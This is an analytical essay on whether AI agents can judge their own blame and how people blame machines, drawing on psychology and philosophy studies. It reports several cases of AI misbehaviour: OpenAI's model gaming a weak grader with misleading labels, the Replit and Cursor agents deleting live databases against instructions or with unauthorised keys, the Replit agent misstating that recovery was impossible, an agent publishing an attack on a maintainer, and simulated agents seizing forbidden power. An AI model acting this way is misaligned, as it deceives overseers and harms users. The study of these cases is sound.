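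OpenAI treats the labels as a trick to fool the grader and the confession as an admission of the trick. But the paraphrase of the confession that OpenAI prints mentions the labels only as part of a failed attempt, so the model admits the breach more clearly than the deception. Anyone could also have found the breach by counting the words. Only the model's earlier reasoning shows what matters most for blame, which is that it attached exact figures to sentences it knew might not match them.

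### Why the model might tell the truth

The reward model often can't determine whether an answer followed the instructions. If developers could always tell, they could penalise the violation directly and would have less need for a confession. OpenAI assumes that it is usually easier for a model to give a true account, backed by evidence, than to invent a false one that convinces the judge.

To test this, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher and higher even though a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to comply. Admitting that it had exploited the judge was apparently the easiest way to get a high score for a confession.

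This is good evidence that the separate reward worked for this model, but weaker evidence that it would work for a model that can predict what a judge will overlook. Such a model can easily write "I followed every instruction", and a judge that can't check the answer can't check that claim either. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data.

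### Violations that the model doesn't notice

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The probability that the model disobeyed an instruction and then didn't confess averaged 4.4% across these tests. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction, so the model must have failed to admit a larger share of its violations. That share would have been 8.8% if it disobeyed in half of all cases, and 44% if it disobeyed in a tenth of them.

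OpenAI reports that confessions are generally accurate, and that false confessions and missed violations usually come from honest confusion. Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

Rewarding honesty can't correct such errors, because the model already believes what it writes. If a changed setting made the billing agent's usual command skip one test, the agent would sincerely report no violations. But if it should have checked the setting, it would be blameworthy for something it couldn't report.

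The model's leniency towards its own work could add to these errors, because it may interpret an ambiguous instruction in whichever way makes its answer compliant. Requiring the model to list unclear instructions gives readers some protection by showing where it had to choose between interpretations.

A confession of this kind mainly answers the first of the four questions about the billing agent, which is whether the agent broke a norm. The model's notes on unclear instructions come close to excuses, but the model doesn't have to judge how much blame it deserves. OpenAI also points out that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

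### "A catastrophic failure on my part"

As far as is known, nobody trained the coding agent of the software company Replit to confess. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

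When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when its queries came back empty, and violated explicit instructions. It called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions, and it answered 95 out of 100, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*.

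This looks more like self-assessment than a copied log entry does, because the agent named the norm, accepted that the norm had bound it and judged the breach serious. But it was wrong about the harm. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring an earlier one was impossible. Lemkin tried it, and it worked. The agent's statement that it had destroyed months of work was therefore too harsh, and if its rating of 95 assumed a permanent loss, that was also too high.

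SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion and of lying when it said the data could not be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that all AI systems "lie" and that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The claim could also have been an honest mistake, since an agent trying to escape blame has little to gain from exaggerating the damage. Either way, the agent readily accepted blame but got an important fact wrong in the same conversation, so its willingness to confess did not show that its account was accurate.

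The agent's conduct did not improve after the admission either. On 20 July, Lemkin tried again to freeze the code, and The Register reports that the agent broke the freeze within seconds. Replit made the lasting changes. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the system would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. The company also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. In Strawson's terms, Masad took the objective attitude to the agent, treating it as something to manage, and its apologetic words were irrelevant.

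Writing an apology does not change a language model. The apology can affect the agent's later actions only if it stays in the text the agent reads before acting, or if someone uses it in further training. A person who sincerely admits a fault would normally remember the admission in the next situation, but an agent may start its next session without it.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a similar case from April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. It ran into a problem with its login details, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that belonged to the live database. The command erased both the database and its backups in nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data.

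When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed when it should have checked, had run a destructive command nobody had asked for, and had not understood what it was doing. Not knowing what one is doing can be an excuse, but the agent listed it as a fault. It was right to do so if, like the man at the fitness centre, it could easily have found out.

The reply therefore makes a finer moral distinction than Replit's agent did. But Live Science warns that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that agents can tell people what they want to hear. Crane and Lemkin both already knew that the data was gone. To find out whether his agent's admission depended on what it had done, either of them would have had to accuse it of a deletion it hadn't made.

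### Two verdicts on one blog post

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun approved of something it had done, then apologised for it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run autonomous agents on their own computers. Its anonymous operator had told it to fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. It proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, that made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the proposal.

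In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains the norm behind the decision. Matplotlib requires every contribution of new code to involve a human who can show that they understand it. He adds in a later post that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

The agent responded with a blog post that attributed the decision to Shambaugh's prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It then reviewed its actions in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), dated 11 February. That post calls the attack a "counterattack", counts it as part of the day's work and concludes that one should fight back against discrimination. It applies the norm that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Shambaugh was the offender by that norm, and the post does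 not address whether the agent's first post broke a rule.

The maintainers told the agent that it had violated the project's code of conduct. One urged it to behave and to read the project's policy on AI. Shambaugh replied that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed proposal, and that the code of conduct applied to all contributors. He also offered the agent some grace. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) dates the agent's apology to Wednesday, which was 11 February. In the apology, the agent said it had "crossed a line" and acknowledged violating the code of conduct.

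The two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, since an agent could hold both that its code deserved a review and that it shouldn't have attacked the person who refused one. But the agent changed the norm by which it judged itself, and it adopted the group's norm only after members of the group had reproached it.

The agent's instructions could have led it to either verdict. The operator later shared the document that defined the agent's personality, and Shambaugh published it. The agent was instructed not to stand down if it was right and not to let people intimidate it, but the document's "only real rule" included a ban on being an asshole. After the attack, when the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. If that message arrived before the apology, the agent may have been following an order.

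The Register could not establish whether the agent or a person wrote the apology. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent posted the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. As partial evidence, he cites the timing of the request, the attack and the apology, which all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity.

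About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account or the full discussion. The agent could therefore have found plenty of approval for its first verdict. Adam Smith's warning about a misinformed public applies here to both parties.

Shambaugh knows of no further attacks by the agent, which fits the apology. Accounts differ on whether it made amends by removing the post. The Register reported that someone had taken it down, but Shambaugh later wrote that it had stayed up after the apology. The agent kept submitting code to other projects until it fell silent, after Shambaugh asked its operator to shut it down.

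In the meantime, the agent had returned to the question of blame. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, it argued that people can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas it could only operate within the parameters it had been given. If this argument were sound, the agent would not be responsible for the blog post or anything else it did, and it would have had nothing to apologize for.

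The agent also wrote that a boss who objects only afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. That seems backwards, since the boss who warned has done more to prevent the act. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight. The agent had by then condemned the maintainer, condemned itself and questioned whether it could be responsible at all, so its apology is poor evidence of a settled judgement.

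### Guilt in the agent's instructions

Restitution would be better evidence than an apology because the offender has to give something up. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) report in *Survival at Any Cost?* that agents offered restitution after the researchers gave them a simulated sense of guilt.

Four agents, all running on the same language model, try to survive for 13 turns. Each turn uses one unit of an agent's power. An agent can draw between 0.5 and 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 units from a forbidden grid. The instructions include a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it directly harms people. Agents can also talk and give one another power. In the condition where power is scarce, all four can survive without the grid if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, they start with enough power to survive without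 taking more.

Of the eleven models tested, some almost never used the grid, while others used it heavily even when they didn't need to. Hardly any agent gave power away. Mohammadi and Yavari then added their guilt mechanism to two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B. A variable called cortisol rises whenever an agent uses the grid, and another, called endorphin, rises when the agent gives power to another agent or joins others at a discussion table. Once either variable passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence about it to what the agent reads before its next decision.

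Under scarcity, Gemini's use of the grid fell from 69% to 15%, and Qwen's from 60% to 13%. Agents that had used the grid apologised, invited the others to talk and sometimes gave them power. Mohammadi and Yavari stress that nobody had explicitly told the agents to make amends.

The wording comes close to such an instruction, however. When cortisol is high, the agent reads that it feels strong guilt and has "an impulse to rectify my mistake". The program thus supplies the judgement that the agent did wrong, the guilt and the wish to put things right. The agent chooses how to do so, and one of its few available actions is to give power away. Arkin's ethical adaptor switched off a weapon regardless of the rest of the robot's program, whereas these agents could have ignored the sentence. They usually acted on it, which shows that the text influenced them but not that they judged their own conduct.

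Mohammadi and Yavari compared this mechanism with a simpler method, in which the agents' basic instructions contained the moral and emotional directives from the start. They also tested a version with a memory that stored a sentence about an agent's guilt each time that agent used the grid. The table shows how often the four agents together used the grid in an average run.

| Power supply | Model | Directives from the start | Signal after the act | Signal and memory |
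|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarce | Qwen2.5-72B | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Medium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen2.5-72B | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Plentiful | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Plentiful | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Without the memory, the signal clearly worked better than the fixed directives only for Qwen under scarcity. When power was plentiful, both models used the grid more often with the signal than with the directives. Most of the improvement over the agents' original behaviour therefore seems to come from the words, and their timing usually mattered less.

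Timing may still affect how the agents reason. Some agents that had the directives from the start planned to use the grid first and deal with the guilt by making amends afterwards. Mohammadi and Yavari argue that a signal that arrives only after the act prevents such planning. But it can do so only for the first offence, because an agent with a memory can learn to expect the signal.

The memory helped in every row of the table, but it is hard to say why, because the stored sentence recorded both that the agent had used the grid and that it had felt guilt and an impulse to correct its mistake. Testing a memory that recorded only the use of the grid would show whether the agent could judge for itself that it had done wrong.

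The agents also made restitution to the wrong party. Their use of the grid harmed the people who depended on it, but they apologised and gave power to one another. The paper's main text describes no action that would have let them return power to the hospitals. A fellow agent might have had some complaint about a partner that broke the rules, but an agent that had worked out for itself whom it had wronged would at least have mentioned the patients.

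## How people blame and praise a machine that breaks a norm

After the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a maintainer in a blog post, the people who run matplotlib reproached it much as they would have reproached a person. Replit's chief executive treated his company's agent as a product to repair. To study how people in general respond, psychologists have given them short stories in which a person or a machine breaks a norm, then asked how much blame each deserves.

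### From the breach to the verdict

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe the steps by which an observer arrives at blame. They call their account the path model. The observer notices that something has violated a norm and asks whether the agent caused it. If it didn't, the observer assigns little or no blame. If it did, the next step is to ask whether the agent acted intentionally, and here the path divides:

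- For an intentional act, the observer considers the agent's reasons. In an earlier version, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) put blame at a minimum if the reasons justify the act and at a maximum if they don't.
- For an unintentional one, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (its obligation) and whether it could have (its capacity).

Both branches apply to the billing agent's case. It skipped the test on purpose, so its teammates will ask why, and wanting to finish sooner is a poor reason. It didn't mean to charge anybody twice, so they will ask whether preventing the double charges was its job and whether it could have done so.

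The question about obligation reintroduces the group's norms, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula leaves out. Like the *Audita* system, an observer who follows the path model would blame the reviewing and scheduling agents only if they had a duty to check or help. The model describes how people blame but doesn't settle whether they are right to.

### A robot that knew the risk

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season leads to severe pollution that makes many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

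Each participant read one of the twelve combinations and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the act was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew it would pollute the groundwater and wanted to. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each factor accounts for, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
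|---|---|---|
| Employee, company or robot | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Jarvis knew or didn't know | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| People fell ill or didn't | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Whether the agent knew about the pollution mattered far more than anything else. Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot did it, and they blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less than either, except when it didn't know about the pollution and no harm followed.

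Oddly, the robot got less blame when people fell ill than when they didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human who can be held responsible for the damage. This difference in blame is only just significant for the robot that knew (p = 0.047) and not significant for the one that didn't (p = 0.078). The evidence is clearer that harm affected blame differently for the robot than for the employee and the company.

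If the effect is real, it could mislead an agent that learns from people's reactions. Stuart and Kneer point out that such an agent might come to prefer acts with a higher risk of hurting someone, because people would blame it less when the harm occurred. Stenseke's praise-and-blame agents learned to attempt hopeless rescues for a similar reason.

Participants also agreed that the robot knew about the pollution when the story said so. Stuart and Kneer offered weaker wordings, such as "knew" in quotation marks or "had information", and participants didn't favour these for the robot any more than for the employee. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people literally ascribe knowledge to robots, and with it recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. I find this less convincing than the results for blame. The story stated that Jarvis knew, so participants' agreement partly shows that they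 had read it. They also rated each wording separately instead of choosing between them.

### The breach or the machine?

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a person and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Across three studies, 628 participants read about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed agents that had broken a norm more than agents that had followed it, and the difference was about the same for people and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever one was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

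Other experiments have found that people blame machines more than humans in some cases and less in others. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read stories about crashes, and those who read about machine drivers assigned more blame than those who read about humans making the same mistakes. Awad (2020) studied cars that a person and a machine control together and found that people blame the machine less when both make a mistake.

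In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) swapped the roles of person and machine in a story about hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the person's blame and the machine's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who hacked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
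| An AI tells a person to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and they decide to hack accounts | 26 | 94 |

In each of the four roles, the person received 20 to 40 points more than an AI that did the same thing. The gap was largest for carrying out an order to hack. Carro and Lagnado attribute such differences to autonomy, since a person can refuse an order and participants may have doubted that an AI could. In the path model, this doubt would make the AI's act seem less intentional.

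This might also explain why Meier and colleagues, whose machines acted independently, found no difference. But it doesn't explain why the AI in the third story, which chose the crime itself, still got 20 points less than a person who made the same choice.

### When jurors can't blame the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 199 mock jurors in the United States two of four cases, one of which concerned an AI system that deleted business data. Jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

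The first time, 36% of the jurors put some of the fault on the AI in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anybody. Another gave it 35%, but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings let it. Jurors who saw more capacity for planning or feeling in the AI systems they used every day blamed the AI hardly any more than the rest did (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero). This is some evidence against the idea that people blame machines because they see minds in them, although the jurors rated AI in general, not the systems in the cases.

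Nguyen and colleagues describe three jurors who started with the same division of blame in a case about a leaked manuscript and then moved the AI's 15% differently. The last column is based on a hypothetical $100,000 loss to the victim, with the company and the user each paying for their own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $75,000 |
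| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company, as a court would usually do with an employee's share. The second kept the shares of the company, the user and the victim in the same proportions as before. The third increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's, which left the victim no better off than if the AI's 15% had gone unpaid.

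Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean fault moving from the AI to the victim or user when jurors divide the fault again without the AI. How often it happens depends on where the AI's fault should have gone. If the company should have absorbed all of it, some leaked in 73% of the allocations that had blamed the AI. If the remaining parties' shares should have stayed in the same proportion to one another, some leaked in 27%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds between the two divisions, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included.

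Meier and colleagues found that people blamed one agent less when they blamed the other more. In the mock trials, this trade-off was inevitable because the shares of fault had to add up to 100%. The trials also showed that when people assigned less fault to a machine, they often shifted it to someone other than the company behind the machine.

The jurors' answers also test the path model, though only for people and companies. Before dividing the fault, jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the other two factors (duty and ability to prevent it) received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of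 each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% by chance. The model therefore predicts who gets more blame much better than how much they get. Answering the questions first may also have led jurors to reason in line with the model.

### Praise for a good decision

Researchers have studied praise for machines much less than blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied both in two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 participants. The scenarios used real defendants from Florida and the recommendations of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In the first experiment, a program or a human adviser made a recommendation that a judge followed. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision. Participants rated from −3 to 3 how much they agreed that, for example, the program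 should be praised for protecting the defendant's rights.

Participants blamed programs and humans to a similar degree in both experiments. They gave human judges 0.46 points more praise than programs that made the decision, but gave human advisers no more praise than programs that gave advice. On average, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that the humans or programs deserved praise, perhaps because making a sound bail decision is just part of a judge's job.

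Lima and colleagues suggest that praising a machine may seem out of place. People praise others partly to encourage them and partly to convey their own values, and praising a program as though it were a person might lose this meaning. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the same could be said of blame, but they think people's urge to blame is strong enough to override this. Their experiments didn't test this explanation, and the results of the first experiment fit it badly. If praise for a machine seemed out of place, programs that gave advice should also have received less praise. Perhaps participants gave human judges extra credit for making the final decision.

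### A verdict with other work to do

One difference between these observers and an agent judging itself is the evidence they have. Stuart and Kneer could tell participants in one sentence what Jarvis knew. The billing agent's teammates have to infer why it skipped the test, though its own records may show the reason. This gap may be why Lima and colleagues' participants wanted an explanation so much. Of all the kinds of responsibility they rated, they agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its choice, and they expected this of programs that made decisions as much as of human judges.

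The verdicts also have different purposes. Malle and colleagues describe blame as regulating social behaviour, and Voiklis and Malle list it with praise, apology and reconciliation among the practices communities use to enforce norms. An observer may therefore have reasons to shift blame that are unrelated to what the agent did. Someone who wants compensation for poisoned groundwater, for example, will blame the robot's owner instead of the robot, because the owner has money. But the owner's wealth is irrelevant when a robot judges how much blame it deserves.

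As for consequences, an observer's verdict can lead to sanctions or make the developer pay, whereas the agent's own verdict changes little unless it affects what the agent does next or persuades someone else to act. Neither verdict can make the agent compensate the customers, since it owns nothing. (Whether a machine can deserve blame at all is a separate question.)

### Who escapes when the machine takes the blame

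Stuart and Kneer worry that blaming a machine will let its owners, users and designers escape blame. Lima and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If the law held AI systems responsible, the people behind them could use them as liability shields. A company can also distance itself from a wrong by attributing it to its software, which is known as agency laundering. Their example is Facebook, which blamed its algorithm after its advertising platform created antisemitic categories.

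One reply is that blame can be shared. Lima and colleagues argue that AI systems should be held responsible only alongside the people involved, and observers often judge this way. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants also considered the people and organisations associated with an automated agent responsible for its wrongdoing and deserving of punishment.

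Carro and Lagnado tested this by adding a developer to their hacking story. The developer either ignored the results of a security test or never ran one. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the theft and rated the user's part lower than in the version without a developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. So people can blame a machine heavily and still hold its maker responsible. But these participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong. After a real accident, the developer may be the only one who knows, and observers can't assign the developer a share of the blame for something they haven't heard about.

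People sometimes hold a human more responsible for a mistake when a machine is involved. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies about a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake in processing bank loans, without saying which member was at fault. Participants rated a human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human member themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to the belief that an AI has less autonomy.

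Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) seem to contradict this, since their 321 participants generally attributed more responsibility to the AI when a person and an AI had made a decision together. Both results can hold, because a person may accept more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one and still think the AI bears most of it. The studies measured responsibility, which *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) treats as necessary but not sufficient for blame, as Beckers does.

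Nyilasy and colleagues' result should not reassure anyone worried about the makers, because the extra responsibility falls on the co-worker who happened to work with the AI. *Hiding Behind Machines* raises the same concern about operators, who could become scapegoats for technical failures they had little power to prevent.

Observers can rate the agent, its user and its developer all at 80 out of 100 for blame, but damages are a fixed sum that has to be divided among them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can recover everything owed from any one of the parties at fault. If jurors move the AI's fault to a user who can't pay, a company that was also at fault has to cover that share. The rule doesn't help when jurors move the AI's fault to the victim,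 and in 23 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, it moved to the victim alone.

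## Whether a machine's verdict on itself can be true

Nguyen and colleagues told their mock jurors that an AI can't legally bear fault. Philosophers have no such rule to apply, and the story of the billing agent assumed that a program can deserve blame. If it can't, the agent may still report truly that it broke the rule, which can be checked in the log. But if it adds "I am blameworthy", that statement is false, however carefully the agent weighed its reasons and excuses. "I am not blameworthy" would be true, but only because the agent can't deserve blame for anything.

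### Authorship and the next word

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible for anything. In plain terms, the argument is:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
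4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it. According to Keshet, language models are like the thermometer in this respect. If that is right, the billing agent's "I am blameworthy" is also a kind of reading. Its developers could make such readings more accurate, but the agent still wouldn't be admitting blame.

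At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and software picks a token, usually with some randomness. The same request can therefore produce different answers. Keshet points out that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. If the billing agent runs the test nine times out of ten and skips it on the tenth, the skipped test need not reflect a change of mind. Keshet adds that a model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, yet be unable to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

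The point about randomness is sound but adds little to the argument. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and nobody thinks this would turn a model into an author, so randomness can't be what prevents a model from being one. The argument also needs the claim that a system that calculates probabilities can't be weighing reasons. But a description of a person's decision as cells passing signals to one another wouldn't mention commitment either. Keshet allows that human thoughts may have a purely physical basis, so a low-level description can't by itself show whether a system weighs reasons.

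To close this gap, Keshet draws on two older arguments. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding, and Stevan Harnad argued that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Harnad's argument is most convincing for a model that handles only text. It is less clear how it applies to an agent that merges code, runs it and has to deal with what breaks. Keshet also gives an incomplete description of training, as learning to predict existing text with no sampling involved. Developers now also have models generate whole answers and reward the better ones, as OpenAI did with its confessions.

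Compatibilists, who think an agent can be responsible even if earlier events fixed its choice, usually require the choice to respond to reasons. Keshet replies that language models follow statistical correlations and don't recognise reasons as reasons. One could check part of this by telling the billing agent that attackers are exploiting a hole in the system, or that a change affects only the comments in the code, and seeing whether it treats the test as a sensible engineer would. If it did so across many unfamiliar cases, its correlations would be tracking the reasons. But Keshet's argument depends on the claim that it doesn't recognise them as reasons, which is much harder to test.

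Keshet's reply to functionalism is weaker. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role among a system's inputs, its other internal states and its behaviour. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough, but a functionalist can agree, because the theory also concerns the internal states that link them.

### Conditions a machine might meet

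Other philosophers list the conditions for moral agency and ask whether a machine could satisfy them. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose acts can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be responsible for those acts. This allows a third verdict, "I acted wrongly", between "I broke the rule" and "I am blameworthy". A deontic agent that was not a responsible one could correctly judge that skipping the test was wrong, but it would be mistaken to blame itself. Similarly, one might say that a small child who bites a friend acts wrongly but is not to blame.

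Semler argues that neither kind of agency requires consciousness, so an AI system could in principle be either kind of agent. On Semler's account, existing systems fail because they have no mental states, and so can't act intentionally. They also aren't responsive to moral reasons and lack moral understanding. Semler submitted the thesis in January 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. That doesn't show that they have acquired moral understanding, but someone would have to examine the newer systems before applying Semler's verdict to them.

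The philosopher Christian List is similarly optimistic about the long run. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, summarises List's three conditions. The agent must be able to make normative judgements about its choices and act on them correctly, get the information those judgements require, and have enough control to choose between its options. List thinks a corporation can meet the first condition by having an ethics committee or a compliance department. The billing agent might meet it with a process that checks whether skipping a test is acceptable and blocks the merge if it isn't. To meet the other two conditions, the agent would need access to the contributor guide and the ability to wait.

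These conditions seem rather easy to meet, which is a reason to worry about them. The process might only consult a list that somebody else wrote. Zacharus Gudmunsen describes a similar case, which he calls the "Moral Decision Machine", in a 2024 paper. The machine responds to moral reasons as competently as people do, but only by deferring to others, and Gudmunsen thinks there are good grounds to doubt that it is a responsible agent.

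People defer too. Children take most of their morality from adults, and few adults work out for themselves why bribery is wrong. But people can reject what others taught them. Chen's experiments suggest that many language-model agents are poor at rejecting norms, since they copied their group's norm even when it favoured the other side. Giving agents good arguments against a norm they had just learned would test this ability more directly.

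### What blaming requires of its target

Gogoshin starts from the practice of blaming and works back to the capacities it requires. We can't see one another's reasons, and we rarely ask for them when someone behaves well. A man who helps a stranger to impress bystanders gets the same approval as one who cares about the stranger. Blame doesn't act directly on people's reasons either. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him a motive to keep his next promise, but that motive may be to avoid more resentment, and the resentment isn't what made breaking the promise wrong.

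Gogoshin concludes that our practices require and encourage only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms, so a robot with that capacity would be morally responsible and a member of the moral community. Being programmed would not disqualify the robot, because people also condition one another through praise and blame. Gogoshin also cites the philosopher Susan Wolf's point that someone whose character makes cruelty impossible still deserves praise for being kind.

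Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, although others treat them as having it. This view would awkwardly make an agent responsible if it skipped a test once in five hundred merges, but perhaps not if it skipped the test every time. Adam and colleagues' logic had a similar fault, since an agent that expected its own breaches could no longer be ashamed of them. A defender of Gogoshin's view could answer that an agent may have a capacity it doesn't use. If the agent runs the test whenever a supervisor is watching, it evidently can comply.

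The view also makes only part of the agent's verdict true. Gogoshin separates responsibility in this behavioural sense from deserving blame, which requires more. Gogoshin (2024) sharpens the separation in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, arguing that AI systems without a capacity for autonomous moral reasoning are never praiseworthy or blameworthy. So a norm-abiding billing agent could be right that it was a responsible member of the team in Gogoshin's sense, but wrong that it deserved blame.

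Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask instead whether blaming a machine does any good. They doubt that blame can make an AI system suffer, as retribution would require, and they reject retribution anyway. But blame has other uses. A pedestrian who blames a self-driving car for putting speed before safety stands up for her own safety and shows other people which rules she cares about, even if the car understands nothing. People protest against long-dead slaveholders in the same way. Blame can also change a system's behaviour if the system learns from it, start a conversation about what went wrong, or lead users to stop relying on the system.

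Altehenger and Menges present these uses as a reason to blame AI systems, though one that other considerations may outweigh, and not as evidence that the systems are blameworthy. They even suggest that blaming a machine that doesn't deserve it may be acceptable, since the usual objection to undeserved blame is that it harms the person blamed.

A machine's false verdict on itself could still harm others. Altehenger and Menges share the worry that blaming a machine lets the people behind it escape blame. An agent that takes all the blame has the same effect, even if no one else blames it. Replit's agent took the blame for the deletion, although the company had not yet separated development databases from live ones.

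Gogoshin also describes two attempts to recast the dispute. In one, Behdadi and Munthe say they think the debate over whether machines are moral agents is hopelessly confused, and they would rather ask which machines should take part in society, and to what extent. Answering that question would help a team decide whether to let an agent merge code, but the team still wouldn't know whether the agent deserved blame for skipping the test.

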